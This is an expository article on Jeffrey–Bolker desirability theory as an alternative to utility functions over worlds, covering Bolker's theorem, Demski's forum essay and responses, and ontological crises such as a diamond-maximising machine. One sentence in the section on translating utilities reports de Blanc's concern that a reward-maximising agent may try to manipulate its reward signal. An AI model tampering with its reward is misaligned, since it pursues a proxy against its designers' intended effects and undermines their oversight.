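# Jeffrey–Bolker preferences as an alternative to utility functions in AI alignment theory

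## Utility functions over worlds and desirabilities over events

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices ought to fit together. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, such as a person, a company or perhaps a computer program. In the usual model, a rational agent has a probability for each possible outcome and a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how good the agent would find it. When the agent is unsure what a choice will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the choice's *expected utility*, and a rational agent prefers choices with higher expected utility.

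AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Its theorists took this model from economics and philosophy, and much of their work describes an advanced AI as maximising some utility function. Often the function takes complete *worlds* as its inputs. A world is a possibility so detailed that it settles every question, from the position of each atom to whether it rained in Lisbon on a given day.

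In a second, less familiar model, an agent can have orderly preferences without assigning a number to any world. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out this model in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem it rests on. The agent values *events*, which are things it can think about that may be true or false, such as "it rains" or "I press the button". Jeffrey called them propositions. Since 2020 some alignment researchers, chiefly Abram Demski, have argued that this is the better model of a rational agent. Demski's essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* presents the position as close to the standard theory. The position bears on what happens to an AI's goals when its picture of the world changes, and on whether a capable agent has to maximise expected utility over outcomes at all.

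### Lotteries and acts

Easwaran (2014) points out in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that the usual justifications of expected-utility theory start with an agent's preferences rather than with its probabilities and utilities. These justifications use a *representation theorem*, which shows that if the preferences obey certain axioms, then some probabilities and utilities fit them.

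The first requirement is nearly always that the agent's preferences form an ordering. The agent can compare any two options, and if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. This only ranks the options. We can assign higher numbers to options the agent likes more, but averages of those numbers are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. Utilities of 2 and 4 average to 3, and utilities of 0 and 5 average to 2.5. But if the 5 only marks the top of a ranking, a 10 would mark it just as well, and the second pair would then have the higher average.

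John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got round this in 1944 by having the agent rank lotteries as well as prizes. A lottery yields one of several *outcomes*, the final results to which utility attaches, with probabilities the agent knows in advance, as with a fair roulette wheel. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Two more axioms make the method work in general. Continuity requires that when B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it also likes a lottery between B and C at least as much as the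 same lottery with A in place of B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries obey these axioms exactly when some utility function over outcomes represents those preferences by expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The probabilities of an option's possible outcomes are rarely given, so in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage sought to derive an agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. In his model, states describe the features of the world that the agent is unsure of and cannot control, and outcomes are what the agent cares about. An act is a function that takes each state to an outcome. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella takes "no rain" to a comfortable walk and "rain" to a wet one. Someone who would rather stake a prize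 on heads than stake the same prize on tails evidently thinks heads is more likely, and Savage built a probability function from comparisons like this. If the agent's ranking of acts obeys Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability P over states, together with a utility u over outcomes, such that the agent ranks each act f by the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s. This result requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including acts that nobody could perform.

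In Savage's model, an agent has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes, so an outcome has to include everything that affects how good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too coarse to be an outcome and has to be replaced with "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". If company matters too, the description has to include that as well. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Broome (1990) raised the same problem for one of Savage's own examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might or might not drown. For a practical problem, one can usually stop adding detail at a sensible point, but Broome doubted that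 anything short of a complete possible world is enough in principle. Complete worlds do seem a natural choice of outcome, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the idea as popular in ethics.

### One set of events

Jeffrey replaced the separate categories of states, acts and outcomes with a single collection of events. The agent assigns each event a probability and a desirability. "It rains tomorrow" and "I take the train" are both events, and the second differs only in that the agent can choose to make it true. The collection is a Boolean algebra, which means that if it contains A and B, it also contains "not A", "A and B" and "A or B".

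The number that measures how good the agent would find it for an event to be true is the event's *desirability*. To get a feel for it, one can imagine hearing that the event is true and ask how welcome the news would be. Write P(A) for the probability of A and V(A) for its desirability. If A and B are incompatible, meaning that they cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

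This is an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by the probabilities of A and B given that A or B is true.

A traveller is on a train that will arrive on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. She values a punctual trip at 10 and a late one at 0. These are the only two possible outcomes, so the trip's desirability is (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.2), which is 8. The denominator is 1 only because she is already on the train. The day before, when she had an even chance of travelling, a punctual trip had probability 0.4 and a late trip 0.1. The formula then gives (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5, which is again 8. Because the formula divides by the probability of the trip, the result measures how good the trip would be, regardless of how likely it is.

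The zero point of a desirability scale is a matter of convention. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that Jeffrey assigned zero to an event that is true whatever happens, so that good news has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability. On that scale, the traveller on board would subtract 8 from each desirability, giving 2 for arriving on time, −8 for arriving late, and 0 for the trip, since she already knows she is taking it.

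A late trip was worth exactly 0 on the first scale because of what might follow from it. Suppose she has a connection to catch. Arriving late but in time for it has probability 0.15, and she values that at 2. Arriving too late for it has probability 0.05, and she values that at −6. The formula gives (0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × (−6)) / 0.2, which is 0, the original value. A missed connection can be divided further. There may be another train that evening (probability 0.04, value −4) or none until morning (probability 0.01, value −14), and their weighted average is −6. A night in the station could in turn be warm or freezing, alone or in good company. The desirability of the whole trip stays at 8 through every split. Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* lists among the distinctive features of Jeffrey's formula that it gives the same answer however the agent divides up the possibilities.

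Splitting an event into cases doesn't affect its desirability, but changing the agent's beliefs can. Suppose the traveller hears that the evening service is likely to be cancelled, so the two probabilities swap, becoming 0.01 for another train that evening and 0.04 for none. A missed connection now has a desirability of −12, a late arrival −1.5 and the trip 7.7, although her tastes haven't changed. Broome observes that in Jeffrey's model the value of every event depends on what the agent thinks probable.

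In Bolker's mathematics, no possible event is described in full detail. The collection of events is *atomless*: every event except the impossible one contains a smaller possible event. One may still picture an event as the set of worlds in which it is true, but no set with just one world belongs to the collection, because it could not be split. The usual defence of this assumption is that one can always add a coin toss. "She is stuck until morning" divides into "she is stuck until morning and the coin lands heads" and "she is stuck until morning and the coin lands tails", and a second toss divides each of those. Nobody has ever thought through infinitely many coin tosses, so for any actual mind this is an idealisation, but it is a useful one. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to study agents that work out what they value, because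 the collection already includes every more detailed description of an option, and each can be assigned a probability and a desirability.

### The axioms and Bolker's theorem

So far we have taken probabilities and desirabilities as given. A representation theorem has to start with only a ranking of events and derive them from that ranking. Bolker needed the ranking to meet four conditions.

*Ordering* requires that the agent can compare any two events and that its comparisons are transitive. The ranking leaves out the impossible event, because it makes no sense to ask how good it would be if that event were true.

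The model's distinctive condition is *averaging*. If A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them; if the agent is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B". The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* illustrates this with two museums in Los Angeles. Someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty should find visiting one or the other worse than surely visiting the first and better than surely visiting the second. This is hard to dispute, because "A or B" can only come true through A or through B. Averaging resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, but Broome points out that it is much weaker. Independence covers mixtures of two prospects in any proportions, while Jeffrey's model combines them only in the proportions given by the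 agent's own beliefs.

Averaging also means that the collection cannot contain events to which the agent gives probability zero. If B had probability zero, the formula would make "A or B" exactly as desirable as A, however bad B was, and averaging forbids that. Bolker's answer was that an agent can leave such events out.

*Impartiality* concerns a test of whether two equally good events, A and B, are equally probable. One joins each to a third event C, which is better or worse than they are, and checks whether the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", where no two of the three events can be true together. Impartiality requires the result to be the same whichever such C one uses. For example, suppose the agent values A and B at 4 each and C at 10, and C has probability 0.1. If A and B also have probability 0.1 each, "A or C" and "B or C" both have value 7. If A has probability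 0.2 instead, the value of "A or C" drops to 6, because the larger share of A dilutes C.

Few people would find this axiom obvious without already believing the formula. Jeffrey admitted that it "is there because we need it". Broome finds it unsatisfactory that an axiom meant to support expected-utility theory should need that theory to explain it, but adds that Savage's theory has an axiom in the same position. Savage's axiom requires that a person who would rather stake one prize on rain than on snow would do the same with any other prize.

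*Continuity* rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. If A ranks strictly between B and C, and a series of events, each including the one before, together make up A, then from some point on every event in the series also ranks between B and C. The same holds for a series that shrinks down to A.

Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, first published the theorem as a piece of pure mathematics. A year later Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated and interpreted it for Jeffrey's model. Let the collection of events be atomless, and let it also be complete, which means that it contains the "or" of any set of its members, even an infinite set. If the agent's ranking meets the four conditions, then there are two functions, a probability P and a second function v, such that the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly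 when

v(A)/P(A) ≥ v(B)/P(B).

The function v is desirability multiplied by probability, so V(A) = v(A)/P(A). It can be negative, but like probability it is additive, so v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B) for incompatible events. The weighted-average formula follows, since V(A or B) = [v(A) + v(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]. For the traveller on board, v is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for a punctual trip and 0 for a late one, and dividing the sum by the total probability of 1 gives a desirability of 8. Proving that P and v exist is harder, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention no introduction to the proof that a student could follow. P and V are less tightly determined than the corresponding functions in Savage's theorem.

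In a talk at a 1998 symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) returned to what the impartiality axiom contributes to the theory in *The Logic of Decision*. For any number x, consider the quantity x × P(A) − v(A). It adds up over incompatible events, grows as x grows, and equals zero exactly when x is the desirability of A. Bolker showed that any assignment of desirabilities that averages comes from some family of quantities with these properties. Impartiality ensures that the family has the simple form x × P(A) − v(A), with a single probability function P and a single v. Without it, an agent's desirabilities could average properly but not come from any one probability function. Bolker called the axiom a thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles, which is a little awkward because Jeffrey considered the theory's chief virtue to be that it makes no use of gambles.

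Jeffrey's theory is still a form of expected-utility theory. The desirability of an event is the expected desirability of the ways in which it could be true, and an agent that obeys the axioms ranks events by that expectation. Jeffrey weighted these possibilities by their probabilities given the event, whereas Savage weighted the possible results of an act by the probabilities of states, which stay the same whichever act the agent considers. The larger change is in what the agent values. Savage needed two quantities, the utility of outcomes and the expected utility of acts, which is calculated from the first. In Jeffrey's model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, there is no distinction between desirability and "expected" desirability. The things being averaged are themselves uncertain prospects, whose desirabilities are also averages.

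### From a utility function to desirabilities

An agent that has a utility function over worlds, and a probability for each world, has desirabilities already. Schwarz gives the recipe for a finite number of worlds. To find the desirability of an event A, take the worlds in which A is true, multiply the utility U(w) of each by its probability given A, and add:

V(A) = sum of U(w) × P(w given A).

Since P(w given A) is P(w)/P(A) for every world w in A, P(A)V(A) is the sum of U(w) × P(w) over the worlds in A. If A and B are incompatible, no world belongs to both, so the sum for "A or B" is P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B). Dividing by P(A) + P(B) gives the earlier formula for V(A or B). Averaging and impartiality then hold, provided that every event in the ranking has positive probability.

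Suppose the traveller cares only about the four cases above, so that they can stand in for worlds, with utilities 10, 2, −4 and −14 and probabilities 0.8, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. She can now calculate the desirability of events she never considered when she set the utilities. "I get home tonight" is true in the first three cases. Its desirability is (8 + 0.3 − 0.16) / 0.99, or about 8.2, which is slightly higher than that of the trip as a whole because it excludes the night in the station. Four indivisible cases do not form an atomless collection, but this calculation does not require atomlessness, which Bolker needed to get from a ranking to numbers.

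One can do the same with Savage's model. Once the act is fixed, each state determines an outcome, and a state together with its outcome can serve as a world. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) call such a state "comprehensive". They study rankings of events made up of comprehensive states, and prove that any ranking that satisfies their axioms can be represented by conditional expected utility, for some probability and some utility.

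With infinitely many worlds, an integral replaces the sum. In what Bolker calls the canonical example, v(A) is the integral of the utility function over A with respect to probability, and V(A) is v(A)/P(A). Suppose the train's delay is uniformly distributed between 0 and 60 minutes, and the traveller's utility falls linearly from 10 for no delay to 0 for a full hour. Then "the delay is under half an hour" has desirability 7.5, and "the delay is over half an hour" has desirability 2.5. She can keep halving either range, and each half will still have a desirability. But each exact delay has probability zero, so its utility doesn't affect any of these desirabilities. A second traveller whose utility function was the same, except that it gave −1,000 to a delay of exactly 17 minutes, would have the same desirability for every event of positive probability.

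## The case for dropping fully specified worlds

Demski published *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* on the LessWrong forum in April 2020. The case is "orthodox" because agents still have probabilities, update them on evidence, and prefer whatever has the higher expected value. He objected to one account of where those expected values come from, which he called *reductive utility*.

### Reductive utility

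According to reductive utility, a world is a physical configuration of the universe. It is a full list of facts about the universe's basic stuff, perhaps particles or vibrating strings, such as where each particle is and how fast it is moving. These facts are logically independent, and together they settle everything else. A belief about chairs or elections is then a belief about which list is true. This view is attractive because, if the physical facts settle all the others, a complete list of them leaves nothing out. Demski allowed for small exceptions, such as an agent's beliefs about where in the universe it is.

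In standard reinforcement learning, rewards depend on the agent's observations. If utility is instead a function of fully specified worlds, an agent can care about things it will never observe, such as the welfare of people it will never meet. But its utility function can't depend on anything outside the world, so any moral facts the agent is uncertain about have to follow from facts about the universe. And if the agent cares about beauty but its worlds are lists of facts about quarks, its utility function has to include some way of identifying beauty from those facts.

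Lastly, the utility function has to be computable, meaning that some program can take a description of a world and a margin of error, work out the utility to within that margin, and stop. This is required because an agent can hardly use a function it cannot evaluate. If a brain is a kind of computer, it is also hard to see how it could have preferences that no computer could calculate. The requirement excludes some simple-looking preferences about infinite futures, such as wanting to press a button at least once.

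Demski had met this view only in conversation and worried that he was attacking a straw man, but at least one reader did hold it. In a review posted under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Ben Pace described reading the first half with dread because it set out an assumption behind Pace's own thinking about probability. Pace gave the essay a top score in the forum's review of posts from 2020, but couldn't remember why it mattered that utility be computable. Demski replied that the essay had combined three points: beliefs can attach directly to events, utilities can too, and once they do, it is less strange if no program could calculate the utility of a complete world. He had set up a false dichotomy to make all three points at once, but the first two don't depend on the third.

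### Starting from what the agent can think about

Demski's alternative starts with the agent instead of the universe. The agent's beliefs can be about anything it can think about, including tables and quarks. It infers both from its senses, although the inference to quarks is much longer. Events about tables and events about quarks therefore belong to the same collection, and the agent can care about tables without first defining them in terms of quarks, even if it believes that tables are made of quarks.

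His argument against requiring complete worlds can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. However much detail an agent has put into its description of a possibility, it can always add more.
2. Agents can compare events that they have described only in part.
3. An agent's options are events, so to choose between them it needs only the values of events.
4. Therefore a theory of rational preference can do without complete worlds and the utilities attached to them.

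Someone picturing a picnic can add the colour of the blanket, then the number of ants on it, and later some kind of fact they had no concept for when they started. In the discussion under the essay, Demski suggested that one could keep adding facts even if they made no physical difference. He would treat a final clause such as "and there is nothing else" as one more claim about the picnic. He also saw that the first premise could weaken his own position. If people's descriptions are sometimes complete and sometimes not, that counts against a set of worlds and equally against Bolker's atomless collection, in which no description is ever complete.

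The second premise fits a good deal of ordinary behaviour. One commenter pointed out that a person who sees a $100 bill on the ground picks it up without working out what to spend it on, and a general can prefer one manoeuvre to another without planning the war to its end. Demski replied that such judgments may still rest on a utility function. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, estimates how good an unfinished position is without playing out every continuation, but it learned to do this from the results of finished games. Similarly, the general can choose without consulting complete outcomes at the time, but he may have needed to score some in order to learn to judge well.

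In Jeffrey's theory, the agent at least compares only things that could happen. Theories built on gambles also require it to evaluate impossible gambles. Broome gives the example of a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin can control the weather, yet the agent has to judge how much it would like the gamble.

Another commenter objected that an event can cover possibilities of very different quality, so it is often impossible to say which of two events is better without knowing how likely each possibility is. A ranking of events therefore depends on settled probabilities, and people revise their probabilities just by thinking longer. Jeffrey's model does work this way, since desirability in it always depends on belief. This makes the second premise more demanding than it looks, but it gives no reason to bring back worlds, because these probabilities are also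 assigned to events.

Jeffrey's theory bears mainly on the third premise. Both models let an agent evaluate an option by splitting it into cases. But under reductive utility, only worlds have values of their own, and the value of anything larger derives from theirs. In Jeffrey's theory, "I miss my connection" and "I take the train" both have desirabilities of their own. The agent can stop splitting at any point, provided that its values for the parts and the whole satisfy the averaging formula.

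Demski compared this to situation semantics, which interprets sentences using partial situations rather than complete possible worlds. He also compared it to pointless topology. Topology, the mathematics of shape and continuity, usually treats a space as a set of points. Pointless topology starts with regions, which are similar to events, and the ways they overlap. It doesn't assume that regions consist of points.

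A commenter found the comparison with topology inexact. Pointless topology keeps the functions of ordinary topology but reverses their direction. For example, a function that gives the temperature at each point on a map becomes a rule that takes a range of temperatures, such as 10 to 20 degrees, and returns the region where the temperature is in that range. A pointless utility function would likewise take a range of utilities and return an event, whereas desirability assigns numbers to events. The objection also suggests that one could give up worlds and still have something very like a utility function.

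### Coarser outcomes

Several commenters did not want to defend utilities over quarks. One argued that the inputs to a utility function are models of the world, and that we decide how much detail to include in them. A chess program might need only win, draw and loss as outcomes. Everything else about the board affects how probable these are. When the program learns something new about its opponent, its probabilities change, but its utility function needs no new inputs.

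Such a function can give expected values to arbitrary events, though Demski doubted this. The chess program can work out the value of "I give up my queen" from its three outcomes, just as the traveller valued getting home tonight from her four cases. This exposes a gap in the argument for dropping worlds. Even if an agent can always add detail, it doesn't follow that the detail will always matter to it. For example, the chess program can always describe a game in more detail, but only the three outcomes matter to it.

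For agents with wider interests, Demski had a better answer that draws on Savage. Savage meant his theory for "small worlds", simplified scenes that an agent abstracts from its experience. For example, an agent deciding whether to break another egg into an omelette needs to consider only a few outcomes. But it has to get the value of a spoiled omelette from outside the scene. It may also have to enlarge the scene if it discovers that something important was left out, such as a guest's egg allergy. And the values it uses in this decision should agree with those it uses in related ones. Demski argued that a theory of how simple and detailed scenes fit together would look much like Jeffrey's, where the averaging formula connects the two.

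Another commenter thought the phrase "possible world" caused the trouble. Probability theory begins with a set of mutually exclusive results, such as heads and tails, and we can say that a coin has an even chance of landing heads without imagining two whole universes. If a "world" is only a result in a model of this kind, the standard axioms of probability need no change. This rebuts the claim that worlds are physical configurations. But the commenter also held that utility, like probability, attaches to events rather than to single results, which is close to what Demski wanted.

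Someone still has to choose the list of results, and the list may be too short. A forum user gave the example of a person who is tossing a coin to measure its bias when a magician swaps it for one with two heads. A model that assumes every toss comes from one coin with a fixed bias cannot represent the swap. To explain the run of heads, the person needs a larger set of possibilities and a way to carry over their earlier beliefs. The same applies to values, which is Demski's point about small worlds.

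Pressed by the commenter who favoured coarse models, Demski agreed that he hadn't made much of a case against utility functions. He had shown a plausible and perhaps more useful alternative to one particular view that includes them, and he credited Jeffrey with most of the ideas, decades earlier. In another review under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the framework interesting but the case for it weak. Kosoy was frustrated that the essay never defines the framework precisely. A complete proposal, Kosoy wrote, would specify the language in which the agent forms its events and how observations change their desirability, and would then prove something that could guide action. Bolker's theorem does supply a precise definition, but it starts from an agent that already has a collection of events and a ranking of them, so it leaves the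 rest of Kosoy's demand unmet.

### How people evaluate choices

Demski also thought that events were closer to human psychology. He found it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, and easier to believe that they have expectations about events. He thought something similar might be true of neurons, although no brain would obey Jeffrey's axioms exactly.

One commenter described a contrary experience. When judging an action, this person considered what was likely to happen, how probable various features of the result were, and how good those features would be. The estimates were rough and usually not numerical, but the process felt like an imprecise version of calculating expected utility. To the commenter, accepting Jeffrey's theory seemed to require pretending that none of this happened.

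Pace replied with a different report. Pace was choosing between playing a videogame with a friend, working with a colleague, and practising the piano. Pace pictured each option and noticed no further step of applying a utility function to the picture. The game was unappealing because Pace didn't expect much of a shared experience from the one the friend had chosen. If it became appealing, that would be because Pace expected the two of them to solve problems together, and this felt like learning which events were within reach. The first commenter answered that a shift in expectations is just a change in the probabilities of outcomes, which the standard theory handles well.

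Both reports are compatible with both theories. An agent of Jeffrey's kind can evaluate an action without pretending, by imagining its results and weighing them by their probabilities. And someone with a utility function doesn't have to imagine every outcome separately. The first commenter compared this to understanding a function of the real numbers, which nobody does by picturing the numbers one at a time. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise calls it a misunderstanding to think that expected-utility theory requires constant explicit calculation. It gives the example of someone walking to a shop for soap who could at any moment turn round, start running or hum the national anthem. This person may be choosing as the theory recommends without ever stopping to compare all these options.

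These reports favour events in one respect, because what people say they imagine is much less detailed than one of Savage's all-inclusive outcomes. "We solve problems together" doesn't specify whether the friends quarrel afterwards or how late they go to bed, and either could matter to them. It is an event whose value already accounts for what might follow.

### Whether the worlds can be recovered

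Even if an agent can think only about events, a theorist might be able to reconstruct worlds from them. Suppose a coin is tossed forever, and the events are those that finitely many tosses can settle, such as "the first three tosses land heads". This collection is atomless, because one more toss splits any event in it. An endless sequence of heads and tails would be a world, because it would settle every question, but no such sequence is an event in the collection.

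The sequences can't be recovered by *completing* the collection, which means adding an event wherever the "or" of infinitely many events is missing. A commenter proposed this, with the smallest possible events in the enlarged collection serving as the worlds, and Demski accepted it. But every possible event in the completed collection includes a possible event from the original one, and since the original event splits in two, the event that includes it does too. The completed collection is therefore also atomless, meaning it has no smallest possible events. In Bolker's theorem the collection is already complete, so completing it adds nothing.

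A theorist can also treat ultrafilters as worlds. An *ultrafilter* picks, for each event, either that event or its negation, so that any finite number of its picks could be true together. It amounts to a consistent set of answers to every question the agent could ask. In the coin example, each endless sequence gives one ultrafilter. These worlds are not events, and the agent has no preferences between them.

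Demski had heard that ultrafilters could turn desirabilities back into a utility function, but that the method was non-constructive, meaning it would prove that such a function exists without giving a way to find it. He hadn't been able to locate the construction. How hard the worlds are to find depends on the collection of events. For an arbitrary collection, the usual proof that there are enough ultrafilters uses a form of the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. The coin example doesn't need the axiom, because one can go through a list of the events and decide whether each one happens, consistently with the earlier decisions.

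For an agent that meets all of Bolker's conditions, the Radon–Nikodym theorem, a standard result in measure theory, guarantees that some utility function over the ultrafilters that serve as worlds yields exactly the agent's desirabilities. But each of these worlds has probability zero, so the agent's preferences never determine the utility of a particular world, just as the second traveller's preferences could not reveal a horror of a delay of exactly 17 minutes.

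The pointless kind of utility function avoids this arbitrariness. It assigns to each number x the largest event whose every part has a desirability of at least x. For the traveller whose utility fell steadily from 10 to 0 over an hour's delay, the event for x = 5 is "the delay is at most half an hour". Together, these events contain everything her preferences determine about utility, and they can be found without mentioning worlds. The commenter who objected to the comparison with topology was right that one can discard worlds and keep a utility function of sorts.

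Without Bolker's continuity condition, there may be no utility function to recover. In the example of the endless coin tosses, an agent could assign a desirability of 0 to every event that excludes an unbroken run of heads, and 1 divided by the event's probability to every event that allows one. "The first toss lands heads" is then worth 2, "the first two tosses land heads" is worth 4, and the whole prospect, before any toss, is worth 1. These values obey the averaging formula, since heads on the first toss is worth 2, tails is worth 0, and their average is 1.

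No utility function over sequences gives these values. Once a tail has appeared, every way of continuing is worth 0, so the sequences that contain a tail must have utility 0, except perhaps for some whose total probability is zero. The only other sequence, the unbroken run of heads, also has probability zero, so it adds nothing to the expected utility, however good it is. The expected utility before the first toss would be 0, but the agent's desirability is 1.

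Bolker's continuity condition excludes this agent. "There is a tail in the first n tosses" is worth 0 for every n, and as n grows, these events together make up the whole prospect, so its value would have to jump from 0 to 1 in the limit. The condition also implies that probabilities add up over infinitely many events. Demski counted it as an advantage of Jeffrey's theory that they need not, since no agent could enforce such a rule by checking finitely many of its beliefs. Dropping the continuity condition would allow agents whose preferences no utility function over worlds can reproduce, but Bolker's theorem would no longer apply to them.

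## What happens to preferences when an agent's world-model changes

So far, the agent's beliefs have changed while its collection of events stayed the same. Real agents also revise the collection when they draw new distinctions, think of possibilities they had overlooked, or give up concepts that turn out to describe nothing. If an agent's goal depends on a concept it has given up, the agent may be unable to tell which options serve the goal.

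In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says that such an agent faces an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology here is the model it uses to predict the results of its actions, including the states and objects in that model. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined. The new model may not mention atoms at all, and the agent can't plan until it has worked out what its goal now means.

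The standard example in alignment is a machine built to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers might define diamond as a lattice of carbon atoms, each bonded to four neighbours, and give the machine a model in which atoms are the smallest things. Later the machine learns that atoms have parts, which are disturbances in quantum fields. A jeweller who learned this would still recognise diamonds. But the machine's utility function takes arrangements of atoms as inputs, and its new model contains only fields.

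### Translating utilities from one model to another

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by what the agent observes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, maximises a reward signal, and the possible signals stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build a machine care about its effects on the world. The signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the machine may try to manipulate it.

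He proposed translating the utility function instead. For each state s of the new model, the translation gives a probability that s corresponds to each state t of the old one. The utility of s is then an average of old utilities:

U_new(s) = sum of P(t given s) × U_old(t).

He looked for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that would let either model stand in for the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict what will happen if it moves left. It can use the new model directly, or translate its present state into the old model, move left there, and translate the result back. The two predictions should be as close as possible, and so should the two models' predictions of what the agent will see. He measured the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and had a computer adjust both translations to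 minimize the total.

His test case was an agent in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends with the ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth cell with the old third. It split the middle cell about evenly between the old second and third cells. The right end therefore has utility 1 and every other cell 0, so the agent should still go to the right end, as intuition suggests. If the old cells had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new middle cell would be worth about 1.5 under the same translation.

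De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also matches states only by what the agent would see and how the states respond to its actions, so it can't distinguish two states that are alike in both respects, even if the designers care a great deal about the difference.

A forum commenter doubted that such a crisis would arise, arguing that an AI with a prior and a utility function stated in one ontology could never abandon that ontology. In the commenter's view, the AI would either explain its new observations in the old terms or become more and more confused, and its utility function would apply throughout. De Blanc had a different design in mind, in which programmers would state the utilities in one ontology they understood, translate them into many others, and only then switch the agent on. At the end of the paper, he also suggested that the agent could have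 a single model with utilities for only some of its states and generalise from those to the rest. Such an agent would be in a similar position to one in Jeffrey's theory that has desirabilities for the events it has thought about and has to extend them to new ones.

### Splitting an event

In Jeffrey's theory, the diamond machine may not face a crisis when it learns quantum physics. "The vault holds a diamond" is an event with its own desirability, and it can remain in the collection of events the machine has preferences about. The machine then needs beliefs about which arrangements of fields would make the event true. It can get some of these beliefs from evidence, such as how hard diamonds are and how they refract light, but it can't determine by experiment whether a lattice with one foreign atom in fifty still counts as diamond.

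How much the theory can help depends on how the agent's concepts change. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2016) describes a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. If the planner has thought of a tsunami only as a single possibility, he can split it into tsunamis from the north, south, east and west. If he has never thought of tsunamis, he has to add a new event. An agent may also find that one of its concepts refers to nothing, as chemists did when they stopped believing that heat was a fluid called caloric.

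Splitting is the easiest change to handle. Suppose the machine gives "the vault holds a diamond" a desirability of 10. It then learns that carbon has two stable isotopes, a lighter and a heavier one, and thinks the diamond in the vault is of the light kind with probability 0.9 and the heavy kind with probability 0.1. If the light kind is worth x and the heavy kind y, averaging requires that

0.9x + 0.1y = 10.

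The machine could value both kinds of diamond at 10 and be indifferent between them. It could also value the light kind at 11 and the heavy kind at 1, and would then give up a heavy diamond to get a light one. If it valued the light kind at 9 and the heavy kind at 19, it would do the opposite. All three pairs satisfy the equation, so coherence restricts the new values but doesn't determine them.

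De Blanc's translation would give both kinds of diamond a value of 10, provided it matched both with the same old state. Letting new cases inherit the old value is a reasonable default for isotopes, but it fails where the distinction matters. In an example from London and Mohseni, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and can either divide it or fight over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. "We divide the orange" now covers several possible divisions, and both people do best when the arborist gets the seeds and the baker gets the rind. If they had let every division inherit the same value, they would have had no reason to prefer that one.

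The equation also assumes that a diamond is still worth 10 after the split. Bolker's axioms don't guarantee this, because they govern an agent's ranking at a single time. The machine might think about isotopes, decide that the two kinds are worth 12 and 2, and conclude that the diamond in the vault is worth 11. Its new values average correctly. Dietrich gives a similar case about belief, in which someone thinks a war between two countries is likely. They then consider separately whether each country would attack the other, find both attacks implausible, and conclude that war is unlikely. Their probabilities are coherent both before and after. Judging whether such a shift is rational requires a principle that connects an agent's attitudes at different times.

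### New events and empty concepts

The planner's probabilities already add up to 1, so it can give a new event, such as a tsunami, some probability only by lowering the probabilities of other events. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old events' probabilities the same. According to London and Mohseni, Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) applies this rule both to adding events and to splitting them.

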